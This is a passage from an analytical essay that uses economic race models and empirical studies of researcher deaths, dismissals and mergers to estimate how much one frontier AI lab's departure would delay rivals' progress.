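Here $T$ is the average time a firm would need on its own. In his examples $T$ is about nine years and the discount rate is 5% a year, which gives a required share of 52%. If a lone lab would take two years to reach an AI capability and its investors discount at 10% a year, the required share would be 71%. The share is higher in short races because a lone firm loses little by having to do the work itself.

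Labs that reach a capability a few months late can still sell it, so a runner-up's share of 71% isn't absurd. It seems too high for a capability that gives the first lab a lasting advantage, such as automating its own research, and too low for one that rivals match within weeks.

### Leaders, followers and firms that give up

In the models so far, all the firms are equally close to success. When one is ahead, it matters who leaves.

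Fudenberg and colleagues studied firms whose chance of success grows with experience, in a race that is profitable for one firm but not for two. If the firm behind cannot overtake, it drops out at once, however small the gap. It does so because both firms know that the leader will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival, and that the follower would have to quit then anyway.

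In such a race a follower's departure changes nothing, since it was going to drop out anyway. Losing the leader could be very damaging, because the firms that might have replaced it have already left. They can't return in the model, and although they might in practice, they would lack the experience they could have gained by staying.

Followers stay in the race if they have a chance to leapfrog the leader, meaning to become the favourite rather than merely get lucky. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. A follower might make a preliminary discovery first, or it might catch up before the leader responds because firms see each other's progress only after a delay. As that delay approaches zero, even a tiny lead is again enough to drive the follower out.

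Labs can see their rivals' releases but not everything their rivals have built. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of competition between AI firms, therefore assumes that rivals can observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a lag. This secrecy makes it more likely that followers are still working when a leader leaves the race.

Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found a less drastic pattern, in which the leader works harder than the follower and both work harder as the gap closes. The leader should therefore slow down if a close second drops out, but the departure of a distant straggler should make little difference. Their model has only two contestants, but it suggests that if the leader of a larger field drops out and several followers are almost level, they might speed up because they are now in a close race for first place.

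A simple model of these races lets us separate lost effort from lost knowledge. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) describes Halmenschlager's model, in which two firms each choose an effort of 0, 1 or 2 steps per period. If both are active, each gains one more step by learning from the other. When the firms are level, both choose 2, so each advances three steps per period. Once one firm is at least two steps ahead, it chooses 1 and the other chooses 0.

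Suppose two firms are level, each with 12 steps to go. If both stay in the race, they would finish in four periods. If one leaves, the other is in the same position as a leader whose rival has stopped, so it should move one step at a time and need 12 periods. Half of the lost speed comes from working less hard, and half from having nobody to learn from.

If instead one firm is four steps ahead and leaves, the other resumes work at one step per period and finishes four periods after the leader would have. If the follower leaves, there is no delay.

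Doraszelski's 2003 model, in which past work raises the hazard rate, gives the opposite result to Harris and Vickers. A firm that has built up a lot of knowledge can cut its current effort, because its past work may still produce the discovery. The firm behind has less past work to rely on and eventually works harder than the leader. It may work less hard early on, but only if knowledge brings increasing returns.

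In the same model, a firm with plenty of knowledge works harder as its rival learns more, and a firm with little knowledge works less hard. By extension, if a strong rival left, an advanced lab should work less hard and a weak one harder. But Doraszelski's simulations suggest that firms' effort depends much more on their own knowledge than on their rivals'. If that is true of AI labs, the assumption of fixed effort may be roughly right.

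In both of Doraszelski's real examples, a leader responded to a challenger. After Celera entered the race to sequence the human genome, the public project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and sped up sharply during 1999. When a small company called Transmeta unveiled a very low-power chip in 2000, Intel promised to match it in the first half of 2001. Without Celera, the public project would presumably have kept to its slower timetable for longer. Removing a follower can therefore slow a race more than the follower's own chance of winning suggests.

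Rivals also learn from one another whether a goal is possible. Hussain's *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties* describes a model by Choi in which a leader's progress makes its follower speed up, because it shows that a goal the follower had doubted is possible. In Hussain's own model, firms become more pessimistic as time passes without a success, and they do so faster when more firms are trying. Having more rivals therefore raises effort at first and lowers it later. If a lab left early, the others would slow down, but if it left after a long race without a success, they might put in more effort than if it had stayed.

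Doubts about feasibility probably matter less for most AI capabilities than they did for cold fusion, Hussain's main example, because a small improvement on an existing model is clearly possible. They matter more for a new training method. If a lab disappeared before showing that its method worked, its rivals might be unwilling to pay for a large test of it.

### What rivals have done in practice

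The best-known estimate of how a rival's absence would affect innovation comes from the PC processor industry, where Intel and AMD together made 95% of sales. In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) used quarterly data from 1993 to 2004 on processor prices, speeds, costs and sales to estimate how much buyers valued speed and how efficiently each firm turned research spending into faster chips. They then simulated the industry as if AMD had never existed.

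Without AMD, the best available chip would have improved 4.2% faster, at 0.624 steps per quarter instead of 0.599. Intel alone would therefore have more than replaced AMD's research, but research spending across the industry would have doubled, from $830 million to $1,672 million a quarter.

The result depends on processors lasting for years. In 2004, 82% of PC purchases were replacements, so Intel had to make chips clearly better than the ones people already owned. Without AMD, it could also have charged about 50% more, which would have made each upgrade more profitable. Consumers would still have been about $12 billion a year worse off, because the higher prices would have cost them more than the faster chips were worth.

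Goettler and Gordon also simulated a race between two firms, each as capable as Intel. The frontier moved at only 0.501 steps per quarter, because fierce price competition left less profit from research. Replacing the two firms with Intel alone would raise the rate by about 25%. Harris and Vickers would predict the opposite for two evenly matched rivals.

But innovation was faster with two firms when buyers cared a lot about quality and little about price, or when firms could learn a moderate amount from each other. The monopolist was faster when firms could learn either nothing or a lot from each other. A lone Intel would also have innovated more slowly than the pair if enough first-time buyers had kept arriving, because it would have had less need to sell upgrades.

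Frontier AI has many new customers, and some of them will pay a lot for a better model. Both facts suggest that rivals would slow down after a lab left. But people mostly rent AI models instead of owning them, and when Goettler and Gordon made chips wear out faster in their model, innovation fell by more with two firms than with one. It would be a mistake to apply the 4.2% figure to AI, or even to assume that it has the right sign. The study is more useful as evidence that a large change in research spending can have a small effect on the pace of progress.

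It also can't show what happens when a leader leaves, because AMD was behind for most of the period. In the simulated industry, AMD never existed, whereas a lab that stopped today would already have taught its rivals a good deal.

Studies of many industries give no simple answer either. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) compared British industries and found an inverted U, with patenting highest at intermediate levels of competition, as measured by profit margins. They argue that firms level with their rivals innovate to escape competition, while firms that are behind give up when competition would leave little to gain from catching up. Goettler and Gordon call the evidence for the inverted U "suggestive". Profit margins also depend on how firms set prices, not just on how many firms there are, so the curve can't show directly what losing one firm would do.

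In *Racing to Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson (1994) used internal records of individual research programmes at large drug companies. They found that rivals' investments were only weakly related, and that the companies seemed to respond more to scientific opportunities and their own strengths than to each other. If so, one company's departure would have had little effect on the others' budgets.

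Lerner (1997) studied computer disk drive makers in the 1970s and 1980s and found that the firms most likely to improve their drives were those behind the leader. Doraszelski cites this as evidence that followers try to catch up. The finding suggests that followers in that industry would still have been active if the leader had left, but it doesn't show whether they would have put in more or less effort without a leader to chase.

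Mergers are closer to a case where a contestant actually leaves the race. Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale studied mergers between drug companies in Europe and found that patenting and research spending fell afterwards at both the merged companies and their competitors. This supports Lee and Wilde's prediction over Loury's. However, companies may merge because they expect research in their field to become less rewarding, which would also make their rivals cut back. A merger also leaves the absorbed company's drugs on the market, so it reduces the number of independent research efforts more than it reduces competition for customers.

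Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of hidden causes because the experimenter decides who is ahead. Zizzo tested the Harris and Vickers model in *Racing with uncertainty* (2002) and found only limited support for it. Leaders didn't invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and investment mostly didn't change with the gap as the model predicts.

In a 2025 experiment, Kassab and Xie found more support for Halmenschlager's model. Pairs of anonymous players ran ten races per session from different starting positions. Players invested most when they were level, less when they led and least when they were behind. They also invested more after a round in which they had gained from a rival's research. Kassab and Xie mention an earlier experiment by Aghion and colleagues in which stronger competition made level firms invest more and laggards invest less, as the inverted-U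 theory implies.

The two later experiments agree that close rivals push each other, so losing one of two tied leaders should slow the other down. The processor result's opposite prediction for equal rivals therefore seems to come from selling durable goods to people who already have them. However, laboratory players may behave differently from AI executives, and the experimenter tells them exactly how far ahead they are.

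### Which assumptions fit AI labs

Frontier labs commit heavily in advance, as in Loury's model. A contract for computing power can run for years, and a lab can't cancel it just because a rival has left. But a lab decides week by week how to divide that computing power between research and serving customers. This is closer to Lee and Wilde's model, because a lab that moves chips to research gives up revenue for as long as the race lasts.

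The remaining labs' response could therefore change over time. Soon after a departure, they could shift some computing power from research to products, because they would worry less about falling behind. Later, when they ordered their next data centres, each would have a better chance of winning and so more reason to order a large one. A departure one year before a capability was due might therefore slow the remaining labs down, even if the same departure five years before might have led them to build more.

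Gan's model of AI labs covers only the division of computing power. In it, each lab races harder when there are more labs, as in Lee and Wilde. Effort could in principle make a large difference, since three racing labs get through the period of fastest progress in 18 months but would take 69 months under a common rule limiting research. That rule adds 51 months, while one lab almost stopping adds only two, because its rivals ease off only a little and keep racing each other.

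AI development is also a series of contests. A lab that loses one round can win the next, so each round is worth less than the whole future of the industry. In Goettler and Gordon's simulations of two equal chipmakers, the leader's position was worth $75 billion more than the follower's when the firms could learn from each other. The difference rose to more than $300 billion when they could not, because the follower eventually gave up. A lab that expects another chance in a few months has less reason to respond strongly when a rival leaves.

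Race models in which the winner gets nearly everything fit the current AI market poorly, because several labs sell similar products at the same time. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the first lab gets a large prize and the rest get little. Under some conditions, firms in its model deploy as early as possible even when they expect a loss from doing so. Firms have less reason to be first if they share the prize. Gan finds a similar result in the extreme case where every lab publishes its findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, so they all slow to the pace they would have chosen together.

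Such sharing also affects how useful the remaining labs' work is. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) examines whether extra effort by the leader makes the follower's effort more or less effective. In a patent race, that depends on factors such as the strength of patents and how easily rivals can learn from one another. If followers learn a lot from a leader, each dollar they spend will achieve less once the leader is gone, which could discourage them from spending more.

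*Agreements Have a Clock* quantifies a case in which the follower relies heavily on the leader. The follower's speed is the pace of its own research plus a gain from ideas that spread from the leader, and this gain grows with the gap between them. Using only its own research, the follower moves at about 13% of the speed the leader would manage at full effort from the same point. If the leader left, the follower could still use ideas that had already spread, but once it had caught up, it would have to work nearly eight times as fast to match the leader's pace. Few of the strategic responses described above come close to producing an increase that large. However, the 13% is an assumption about one leading programme and one weaker rival, and is probably much too low for two labs that take turns leading.

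If one of five similar labs leaves, the other four will probably respond only slightly, perhaps with a 5–10% change in each one's hazard rate. In the first year, they seem somewhat more likely to slow down than speed up, judging by the experiments, the drug mergers and how easily labs can move chips between research and products. In the constant-hazard example, a change of that size would lengthen or shorten the 3-month delay by about 1 to 2 months.

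If only two labs are in contention, losing one could change the other's effort much more than it would in a larger field, because the remaining lab would have nobody close behind. In Doraszelski's two-firm examples, the remaining firm cuts its effort by a third or raises it by half, depending on what the loser gets. The number of labs near the front therefore matters more here than the number building frontier models.

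## How much is lost when an inventor or a research group disappears?

In the race models, a lab's departure removes its hazard rate from the total and affects the rest of the field only by changing rivals' effort. But researchers also share ideas, collaborate and sometimes keep one another out of the field, so a field may lose more or less than the missing person's own work. Economists have measured these effects by studying what happened after scientists and inventors died or lost their jobs.

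Most departures can't be used to measure how much is lost when researchers leave, because people tend to leave for reasons connected with the research. A scientist may quit a field that has run out of good problems, or a company may close an unproductive laboratory, and in either case output would have fallen anyway. An unexpected death or a political dismissal usually has nothing to do with how promising the work was, so it comes close to an experiment that removes researchers at random.

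Output also changes with age and from year to year. Researchers therefore compare the people who lost someone with a similar group who did not:

$$\text{effect}=(\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{affected}}-(\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{comparison}}$$

If a dead scientist's coauthors go from ten papers a year to eight, while the comparison group goes from ten to nine, the death reduced each coauthor's output by one paper a year. This method assumes that the two groups' output would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is more believable if it did so before the death.

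Studies have measured the output of colleagues, of a department and of a whole field, and one can rise while another falls. After a star scientist dies, colleagues may publish less while researchers who didn't know the star publish more. A university may lose a professor who keeps working elsewhere. Only the field's progress bears directly on whether someone was replaceable, and there is much less evidence about it.

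### Colleagues and co-inventors

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 leading American life scientists who died suddenly while still active, at an average age of 57. They traced 5,267 of these stars' coauthors and matched almost all of them to coauthors of living stars with similar careers and publication records. After a star died, the coauthors' output fell by about 8%, with each paper weighted by how often other researchers cite its journal. Their output of papers written without the star fell by about 5%.

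The coauthors' output did not recover in later years. Unfinished projects can't explain much of the loss, since the average coauthor had last published with the star nine years before the death. Coauthors whose topics overlapped most with the star's lost more, but the star's ties to grant committees made little difference. Azoulay and colleagues infer that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas more than a patron. Each star had 47 coauthors on average, so a loss of 5–8% for each adds up to the entire output of two to four coauthors.

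Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, ran a similar study of ordinary inventors using American tax and patent records. They paired each of 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger with a living inventor of the same age who had applied for the same number of patents. They then compared the 14,150 co-inventors of the dead inventors with the 13,350 co-inventors of the living ones. Eight years after a death, the surviving co-inventors earned about 4% less than they otherwise would have, and their citation-weighted patents were down 15%.

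Much of this loss was joint work that could no longer happen. Over the whole period after the death, the survivors' patents fell by about 9%, but the patents they obtained without the dead inventor fell by only about 3%. Adding the survivors' losses to the dead inventor's own lost output would therefore count the same missing joint patents several times.

Inventors who had merely worked for the same employer lost nothing. In firms with fewer than 2,000 employees, they even obtained slightly more patents after the death, possibly because they had better access to the firm's resources.

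A rival AI lab learns from a leader's results without working alongside it, so the losses outside joint work, about 5% for the scientists and 3% for the inventors, are a better guide than the 8% and 9% to how much a lab's absence would slow its rivals. Even these may be too high, since everyone studied had once worked with the person who died. They could also be too low, because a leading lab may produce more of its rivals' ideas than one scientist does of a coauthor's. Jaravel and colleagues also found that inventors lost more when the dead co-inventor had been a higher earner, and showed no clear loss when the co-inventor had earned less than they did. By analogy, followers should lose more from a leader's disappearance than the leader would from theirs.

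Employers can soften the loss of one inventor. *Filling the Gap* (Poege, Gaessler and colleagues, 2022) examines 845 unexpected deaths of inventors in Germany, using records from 1980 to 2014. In the five years after a death, former co-inventors obtained about 2% fewer patents than a matched comparison group. The drop was about 5% among those who worked for a different employer from the inventor who died. Co-inventors at the same employer had no drop and were more likely to be promoted within a year.

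Poege and colleagues think employers needed somebody to take over the work, which gave the survivors leverage to ask for more resources. They had no direct measure of bargaining power, so this is only one possible explanation. If it's right, the studies of individual deaths understate the loss when an entire organisation closes, because no employer is left to fill the gap.

### University departments

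In April 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009) used the dismissals to study every physicist, chemist and mathematician at those universities from 1925 to 1938. Jaravel and colleagues report Waldinger's later finding that losing a coauthor of average quality cut a researcher's publications by 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Losing other colleagues at the same university had no such effect.

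*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared the effects of the dismissals with those of the Allied bombing of university buildings during the Second World War. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the drop lasted. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. If departments' output followed a bell curve, an average department would fall from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd after losing the scientists, and to about the 48th after the bombing.

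The departments lost much more output when the dismissed scientists were stars, which Waldinger attributes to the stars' role in attracting other good scientists. This helps explain how a department could suffer lasting damage even though the colleagues who stayed kept publishing as before. It lost the work of the dismissed scientists and of those who would have joined them.

None of this shows how much science the world lost, because many of the dismissed scientists emigrated and kept working, so part of the work that German departments lost was done in Britain and America instead. A department's losses are better evidence about an identity effect (who makes discoveries) than about a timing effect (when they are made). These losses suggest that an AI lab that lost a tenth of its best researchers could fall behind its rivals for a long time, whether or not AI as a whole slowed down.

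### Whole fields

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) came closest to testing replaceability directly, in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, and counted what everyone else published on the same subjects.

The researchers built narrow subfields by taking each paper a star had led in the last five years of life and finding related articles with the PubMed database's software. One paper by the yeast biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, led to 72 others. The deaths affected 3,076 of these subfields. The researchers compared them with 31,142 subfields built around papers by living stars, matched on criteria such as journal, year and number of citations.

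After a star scientist died, the star's former collaborators published 20.7% less in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Because collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, the total rose by about 5%, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. A disproportionate share of the extra papers later became highly cited.

These counts leave out the star's own papers, which makes the result less striking than it first looks. Suppose that the star would have written a share $s$ of the subfield's papers, and that everyone else writes 5.2% more after the star's death. The subfield then breaks even if

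$$(1-s)\times1.052=1$$

which gives $s\approx4.9\%$. The others fully replaced the volume of work of a star who would have written less than about 5% of the papers, but not that of a star who would have written 20%. A frontier lab with a fifth of the field's research is on the wrong side of that line.

The newcomers took up the subfield's main questions, but they mostly didn't build on the star's work and drew on more recent ideas from elsewhere. This is reassuring if what matters is when a question gets answered, since a different method will do, but less so if other researchers were waiting for the particular method the star was about to publish.

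The newcomers were largely outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, and existing competitors contributed little of the growth. The rival AI labs are existing competitors, so the study gives little reason to expect them to produce much more after a departure. The increase would have to come from new entrants, and in the life sciences it built up over about five years.

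Azoulay and colleagues think the stars had discouraged outsiders simply by being there. Few had formal power to keep people out, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on a panel that judged federal grant applications, and another three had edited journals. Entry by outsiders increased most after the most accomplished stars died. It seems to have increased less where the star's collaborators were close-knit or held influential positions, though these differences were often too small to be statistically reliable.

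American medical schools had more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, many of whom could move into a neighbouring subfield using the equipment they already had. Those who moved did not increase their total output, so the subfields they left presumably lost some work. Frontier AI has no comparable pool of outsiders. A new company could hire researchers within months, but it would need far longer to match the computing power of the lab it was replacing.

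The dismissals in Germany also show what happens to a field when exceptional people arrive. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger compared American patents in the fields of chemists who had fled to the United States with those in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields. Most of the increase came from people who were new to those fields, not from established inventors becoming more productive.

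So newcomers entered a field both when a star arrived and when one died. These results are compatible because the émigrés brought expertise that American chemists could not easily get otherwise, while a star who dies after a long career has already published most of what others need. If a lab closed, its unpublished knowledge would also be hard to get elsewhere. Rivals that hired its researchers might speed up, while the others would have to work things out for themselves.

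### Merton's theory of genius

The émigrés also complicate Merton's claim that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators turn their attention to the problem. Sometimes an exceptional scientist is the reason investigators turn to a problem.

Merton thought that only a group could replace such a person. His main example, in his 1961 essay on singletons and multiples, was the physicist Lord Kelvin. Merton went through some 400 of Kelvin's papers and counted at least 32 discoveries that other people had also made independently. These 30 people included Helmholtz and Cavendish as well as much lesser figures.

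Merton chose Kelvin's 32 multiples because somebody else had made the same discoveries, so they can't show that the group would have covered the rest of Kelvin's work. The deaths of star life scientists are better evidence for Merton's view. No single rival replaced the star, and many people from elsewhere each contributed something.

Replacement by a group may be slow even when every part is easy to replace. Suppose that a capability requires $k$ methods that only one lab has, and that rivals would need an average of $T$ years to find each one. If they search for all of them at once, with a constant and independent chance of finding each, the expected wait for the last one is

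$$T\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\cdots+\tfrac1k\right)$$

If the rivals take an average of one year to find each of ten methods, they need 2.9 years to find them all. They need ten years if they can find each method only after the one before it, but only about five weeks if any one of the ten would be enough. A list of the lab's results that marked each one as something somebody else could have produced within a year would look the same in all three cases.

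### Is a laboratory more than its people?

When a lab disappears, its researchers usually survive and can work elsewhere, so the field may lose very little if the people are what matters. In *Are Inventors or Firms the Engines of Innovation?* (2021), Ajay Bhaskarabhatla and colleagues used 37 years of American patents to separate the contributions of inventors from those of their employers. They could do this because inventors change jobs. An inventor who is prolific at every firm gets the credit, while a firm gets it if everyone becomes prolific after joining. Differences between inventors explained five to ten times as much of the variation in output as differences between firms did.

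The method measures how much firms differ from one another, so firms could contribute more than a tenth or a fifth of invention. If every employer provided an equally good laboratory, the differences between firms would explain nothing, even if nobody could invent without one. The result suggests that inventors who lose one employer can do about as well at another if it has room for them. A few thousand AI researchers could probably find new jobs, but they might have less computing power per person.

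Historical evidence suggests a larger role for organisations. *Inventing Modern Invention* (Hartog, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues, 2024) links about 1.6 million American patents to surveys of industrial research laboratories. Before the 1920s, inventors who worked together were often relatives. Firms and their laboratories accounted for almost all the growth in teamwork between 1920 and 1945, and laboratories produced a disproportionate share of the patents that combined technologies in radically new ways. This is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the studies of deaths, because laboratories may have attracted people who would have done unusual work anyway.

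A laboratory depends partly on people who know how to work together. Jaravel and colleagues found that an inventor's death did the most damage in close, long-standing partnerships. They conclude that partners become more valuable to each other as they work together, beyond any good match they had at the start. If so, a researcher who moves to a new team has to build up that experience again.

Researchers can avoid some of this loss by moving together. *Teams and Bankruptcy* (Baghai, Silva and Ye) studied American inventors whose employers had gone bankrupt. Inventors who had depended on teams later produced fewer and less influential patents. However, past collaborators often moved to the same new firm, and those who did became more productive. A bankruptcy isolates the effect of the loss less well than a death does, because weak research may have helped cause the bankruptcy, but it is much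 closer to the loss of an AI lab.

Unpublished methods are harder to study. When the First World War and the British blockade cut off German chemicals and dyes, American companies discovered how much they relied on German laboratories. The American government then confiscated German-owned patents and licensed many to domestic firms. *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) examined nearly 130,000 chemical patents and found that American invention rose by about 20% in areas where firms had received licences, relative to other areas.

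Like the star scientists who died, the German firms had apparently been holding other people back, in this case with patents. But besides losing a competitor, American firms gained the right to use the inventions, and the patents described at least part of how to make the products. The patents left some things out, which is one reason the chemical company DuPont recruited dye chemists from Germany soon after the war. If an AI lab shut down and kept its model weights and training methods secret, its rivals would have one less competitor but would not get instructions for reproducing its work.

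A rival might instead buy the lab, but buyers don't always continue the work they acquire. In *Killer Acquisitions*, published in 2021, Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma followed more than 16,000 drug projects. Companies were less likely to continue developing an acquired drug if it overlapped with one of their own, especially if they faced little competition. The economists estimate that 5.3–7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample served to shut down a future competitor.

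An AI lab that bought a rival would want the rival's chips and many of its researchers, but would have little reason to keep two separate teams working towards the same model. The field would keep most of the resources but lose an independent attempt. The loss is small if both teams would have run into the same obstacles, and larger if the second team was trying something different.

The historical studies fit frontier AI least well when it comes to equipment. German science departments recovered from the bombing, but they could rebuild, and they needed far less equipment per scientist than an AI lab does. Azoulay and colleagues warn that in fields with large, specialised equipment, what happens after a star's death is likely to depend on who controls access to that equipment. They found effects of similar size in the tenth of their subfields that relied heavily on clinical trials, but they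 had too little data to be confident. Clinical trials are also only a rough stand-in for data centres.

Expensive equipment makes a lab easier to replace in one way, because a new owner can start using its chips much sooner than new colleagues can learn to work together.

### From one researcher to one lab in five

The earlier example of five equal labs, with an expected wait of 12 months, lets us compare the sizes of these effects. The table starts with the basic case and then changes what happens to the rest of the field, assuming that the hazard rate changes by the same percentage as research output.

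| What happens after one of the five labs leaves | Remaining share of the original hazard | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|
| The other four carry on unchanged | 80% | 3.0 months |
| They lose 5% of their output without its ideas | 76% | 3.8 months |
| They lose 15%, about as much as a close partner would | 68% | 5.6 months |
| Outsiders add 5% to the output of the other four | 84% | 2.3 months |
| Its staff join the others with equal resources, but are 30% less productive | 94% | 0.8 months |

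The 5% loss is a reasonable starting point for labs that read one another's papers and study one another's products. A loss of 15% seems too high for ordinary rivals, but it could be too low if one lab supplied most of the new methods, because no death in these studies removed close to a fifth of a field.

The gain from outsiders would probably come too late in a short race. Entrants to the life sciences took years to make up for the collaborators' lost work, and an AI capability that is 12 months away would arrive before a new company could contribute much.

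Staff moving to other labs could make the largest difference. The assumed 30% loss is twice what Jaravel and colleagues found after eight years, because people who leave a closed lab may lose several partners at once, though teams that move together would lose less. The last row also assumes that the researchers have as much computing power as before. That row doesn't apply to a lab that pauses but keeps its people and chips.

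## How much of rival labs' research is duplicated?

The race models deal with a single invention, which a lab either has or hasn't made. AI also improves continuously, as researchers find many small ways to get better models from the same computing power. If a lab leaves, this progress slows by an amount that depends on how much of the lab's research duplicated other labs' work.

Growth economists describe such progress with a research production function. Charles Jones introduced the usual version in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

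$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=\theta A^{-\beta}I^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $I$ is research effort and $\theta$ is a constant. For AI, $A$ usually stands for software efficiency. If this year's methods need a third of the computing power that last year's did to train an equally good model, $A$ has tripled. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly research gets harder as technology advances. The research elasticity, $\lambda$, is the percentage rise in the rate of progress when research effort rises by 1%.

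We shouldn't expect twice as many researchers to make progress twice as fast, as they would if $\lambda$ were 1. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains that a factory that doubles all its inputs can at least make the same goods twice, but two teams that design the same algorithm have achieved little more than one. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, call this the "stepping on toes" effect. The duplication can be accidental, as when two researchers make the same improvement to inkjet printers without knowing about each other, or deliberate, as when firms racing for a patent run parallel projects.

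### Losing a fifth of the research

Suppose a lab that does a share $s$ of the field's research leaves and the others carry on as before. Effort falls from $I$ to $(1-s)I$ and nothing else in the equation changes, so at any given level of technology the rate of progress falls to

$$(1-s)^{\lambda}$$

of what it was. If the lab did 20% of the research and effort is otherwise constant, a year's progress takes 15 months when $\lambda$ is 1, about 14.2 months when it is 0.75, and about 13.1 months when it is 0.4.

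A simple example shows how much duplication these values imply. Suppose each of five equal labs spends a fraction $d$ of its effort on problems that all five are solving, and the rest on problems that nobody else is working on. If progress is proportional to the amount of distinct research, losing one lab slows the field by

$$\frac{1-d}{5-4d}$$

A $\lambda$ of 0.75 then corresponds to labs spending about 60% of their effort on the same problems as everyone else, and a $\lambda$ of 0.4 to about 87%. A lab that does a fifth of the research becomes unimportant only if duplication is very common.

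Research effort in AI is growing, however. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, take staff and experimental computing power at the leading labs to have been roughly tripling each year. At that rate, the four remaining labs would need 2.4 months to grow as large as the original five. If the four keep growing as fast as they would have anyway, the delay cannot exceed 2.4 months, whatever $\lambda$ is.

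| $\lambda$ | Delay to a year's progress, constant effort | Same, effort tripling yearly | Delay to five years' progress, constant effort | Same, effort tripling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 months | 1.7 months | 15 months | 2.4 months |
| 0.75 | 2.2 months | 1.4 months | 10.9 months | 2.4 months |
| 0.4 | 1.1 months | 0.9 months | 5.6 months | 2.2 months |

For distant capabilities, the delay therefore depends much more on the remaining labs' growth than on $\lambda$. If a shortage of chips or money stopped that growth, the delay could be several times longer.

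The table also covers only software efficiency, but labs improve their models by training with more computing power each year too, and one lab's departure doesn't shrink another lab's data centre. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while software efficiency has roughly tripled each year. On a logarithmic scale, software then accounts for about 42% of the combined growth. If $\lambda$ is 0.75 and effort is constant, a year's overall progress would take about 12.8 months after losing a fifth of the research, compared with 14.2 months for software progress alone. Using another estimate they cite, in which software efficiency grows tenfold a year, overall progress would take 13.2 months.

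### Estimates of the research elasticity

Jones and Williams worked out a lower bound for $\lambda$ from studies comparing industries' research spending with their productivity growth. They used a return on research of at least 30%, research spending of 2.2% of output, and productivity growth of 1.25% a year. Raising research by 1% would cost 0.022% of output and raise productivity by about 0.0066%. That is 0.53% of a normal year's growth, so $\lambda$ is at least about 0.5.

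They were sceptical of Samuel Kortum's lower estimate of about 0.2, published in 1992. Kortum measured research output by the number of patents, which showed no clear trend for most of the twentieth century. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates ranging from 0.10 to 0.85. In one study of rich countries, Michael Porter and Scott Stern got values from 0.20 to 0.85, depending on how they set up the equation.

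Some figures in writing about AI are assumptions made for a larger model. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75, following an economics paper on whether ideas are getting harder to find. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy, uses 0.4 for software research in one calculation and 0.14 in the next.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) tried to estimate the exponents for AI. They used the number of published papers to measure research effort in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) average the central estimates for the three fields and get a $\lambda$ of 1.40. This would mean that researchers help one another more than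 they hinder one another, and that a lab's departure would slow the field by more than the lab's share of the research.

Ho and Whitfill themselves call an exponent above 1 unrealistic and say the data are too poor to estimate the individual exponents well. One difficulty is that computing power grew rapidly over the same period. Chan and colleagues warn that some of what looks like software progress may have come from this growth. If so, the estimated returns to research would be too high.

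| Source of the figure | $\lambda$ | Time for a year's software progress without a fifth of the research |
|---|---|---|
| Kortum, from patents | About 0.2 | 12.5 months |
| *GATE*, higher value | 0.4 | 13.1 months |
| Jones and Williams, lower bound | About 0.5 | 13.4 months |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, assumed | 0.75 | 14.2 months |
| Ho and Whitfill, average of three AI fields | 1.40 | 16.4 months |

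The last column again assumes constant effort. Values between 0.4 and 0.75 seem most reasonable for frontier labs, but this is a judgement based mostly on other industries. Frontier labs could easily duplicate one another more than the economy-wide figures suggest, because they are all trying to build much the same product, while firms across a whole economy work on very different things.

### Duplication or harder problems?

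More data of the same kind wouldn't necessarily narrow the range. When technology and research effort both grow at steady rates, $g_A$ and $g_I$, the left side of Jones's equation is constant, so the right side must be too. This requires $\lambda g_I=\beta g_A$, or

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta}=\frac{g_A}{g_I}$$

We can therefore infer only the ratio of the two exponents from steady growth, not the value of either. Cunningham and colleagues take both software efficiency and research effort to triple each year, which gives a ratio of 1. Those figures fit equally well whether both exponents are 1 or both are 0.4. If both are 1, researchers don't duplicate one another's work at all, but research gets harder quickly. If both are 0.4, they duplicate a great deal of it, but research gets harder slowly. If a fifth of the research disappeared and effort was otherwise constant, a year's progress would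 take 3 months longer with exponents of 1 and 1.1 months longer with exponents of 0.4.

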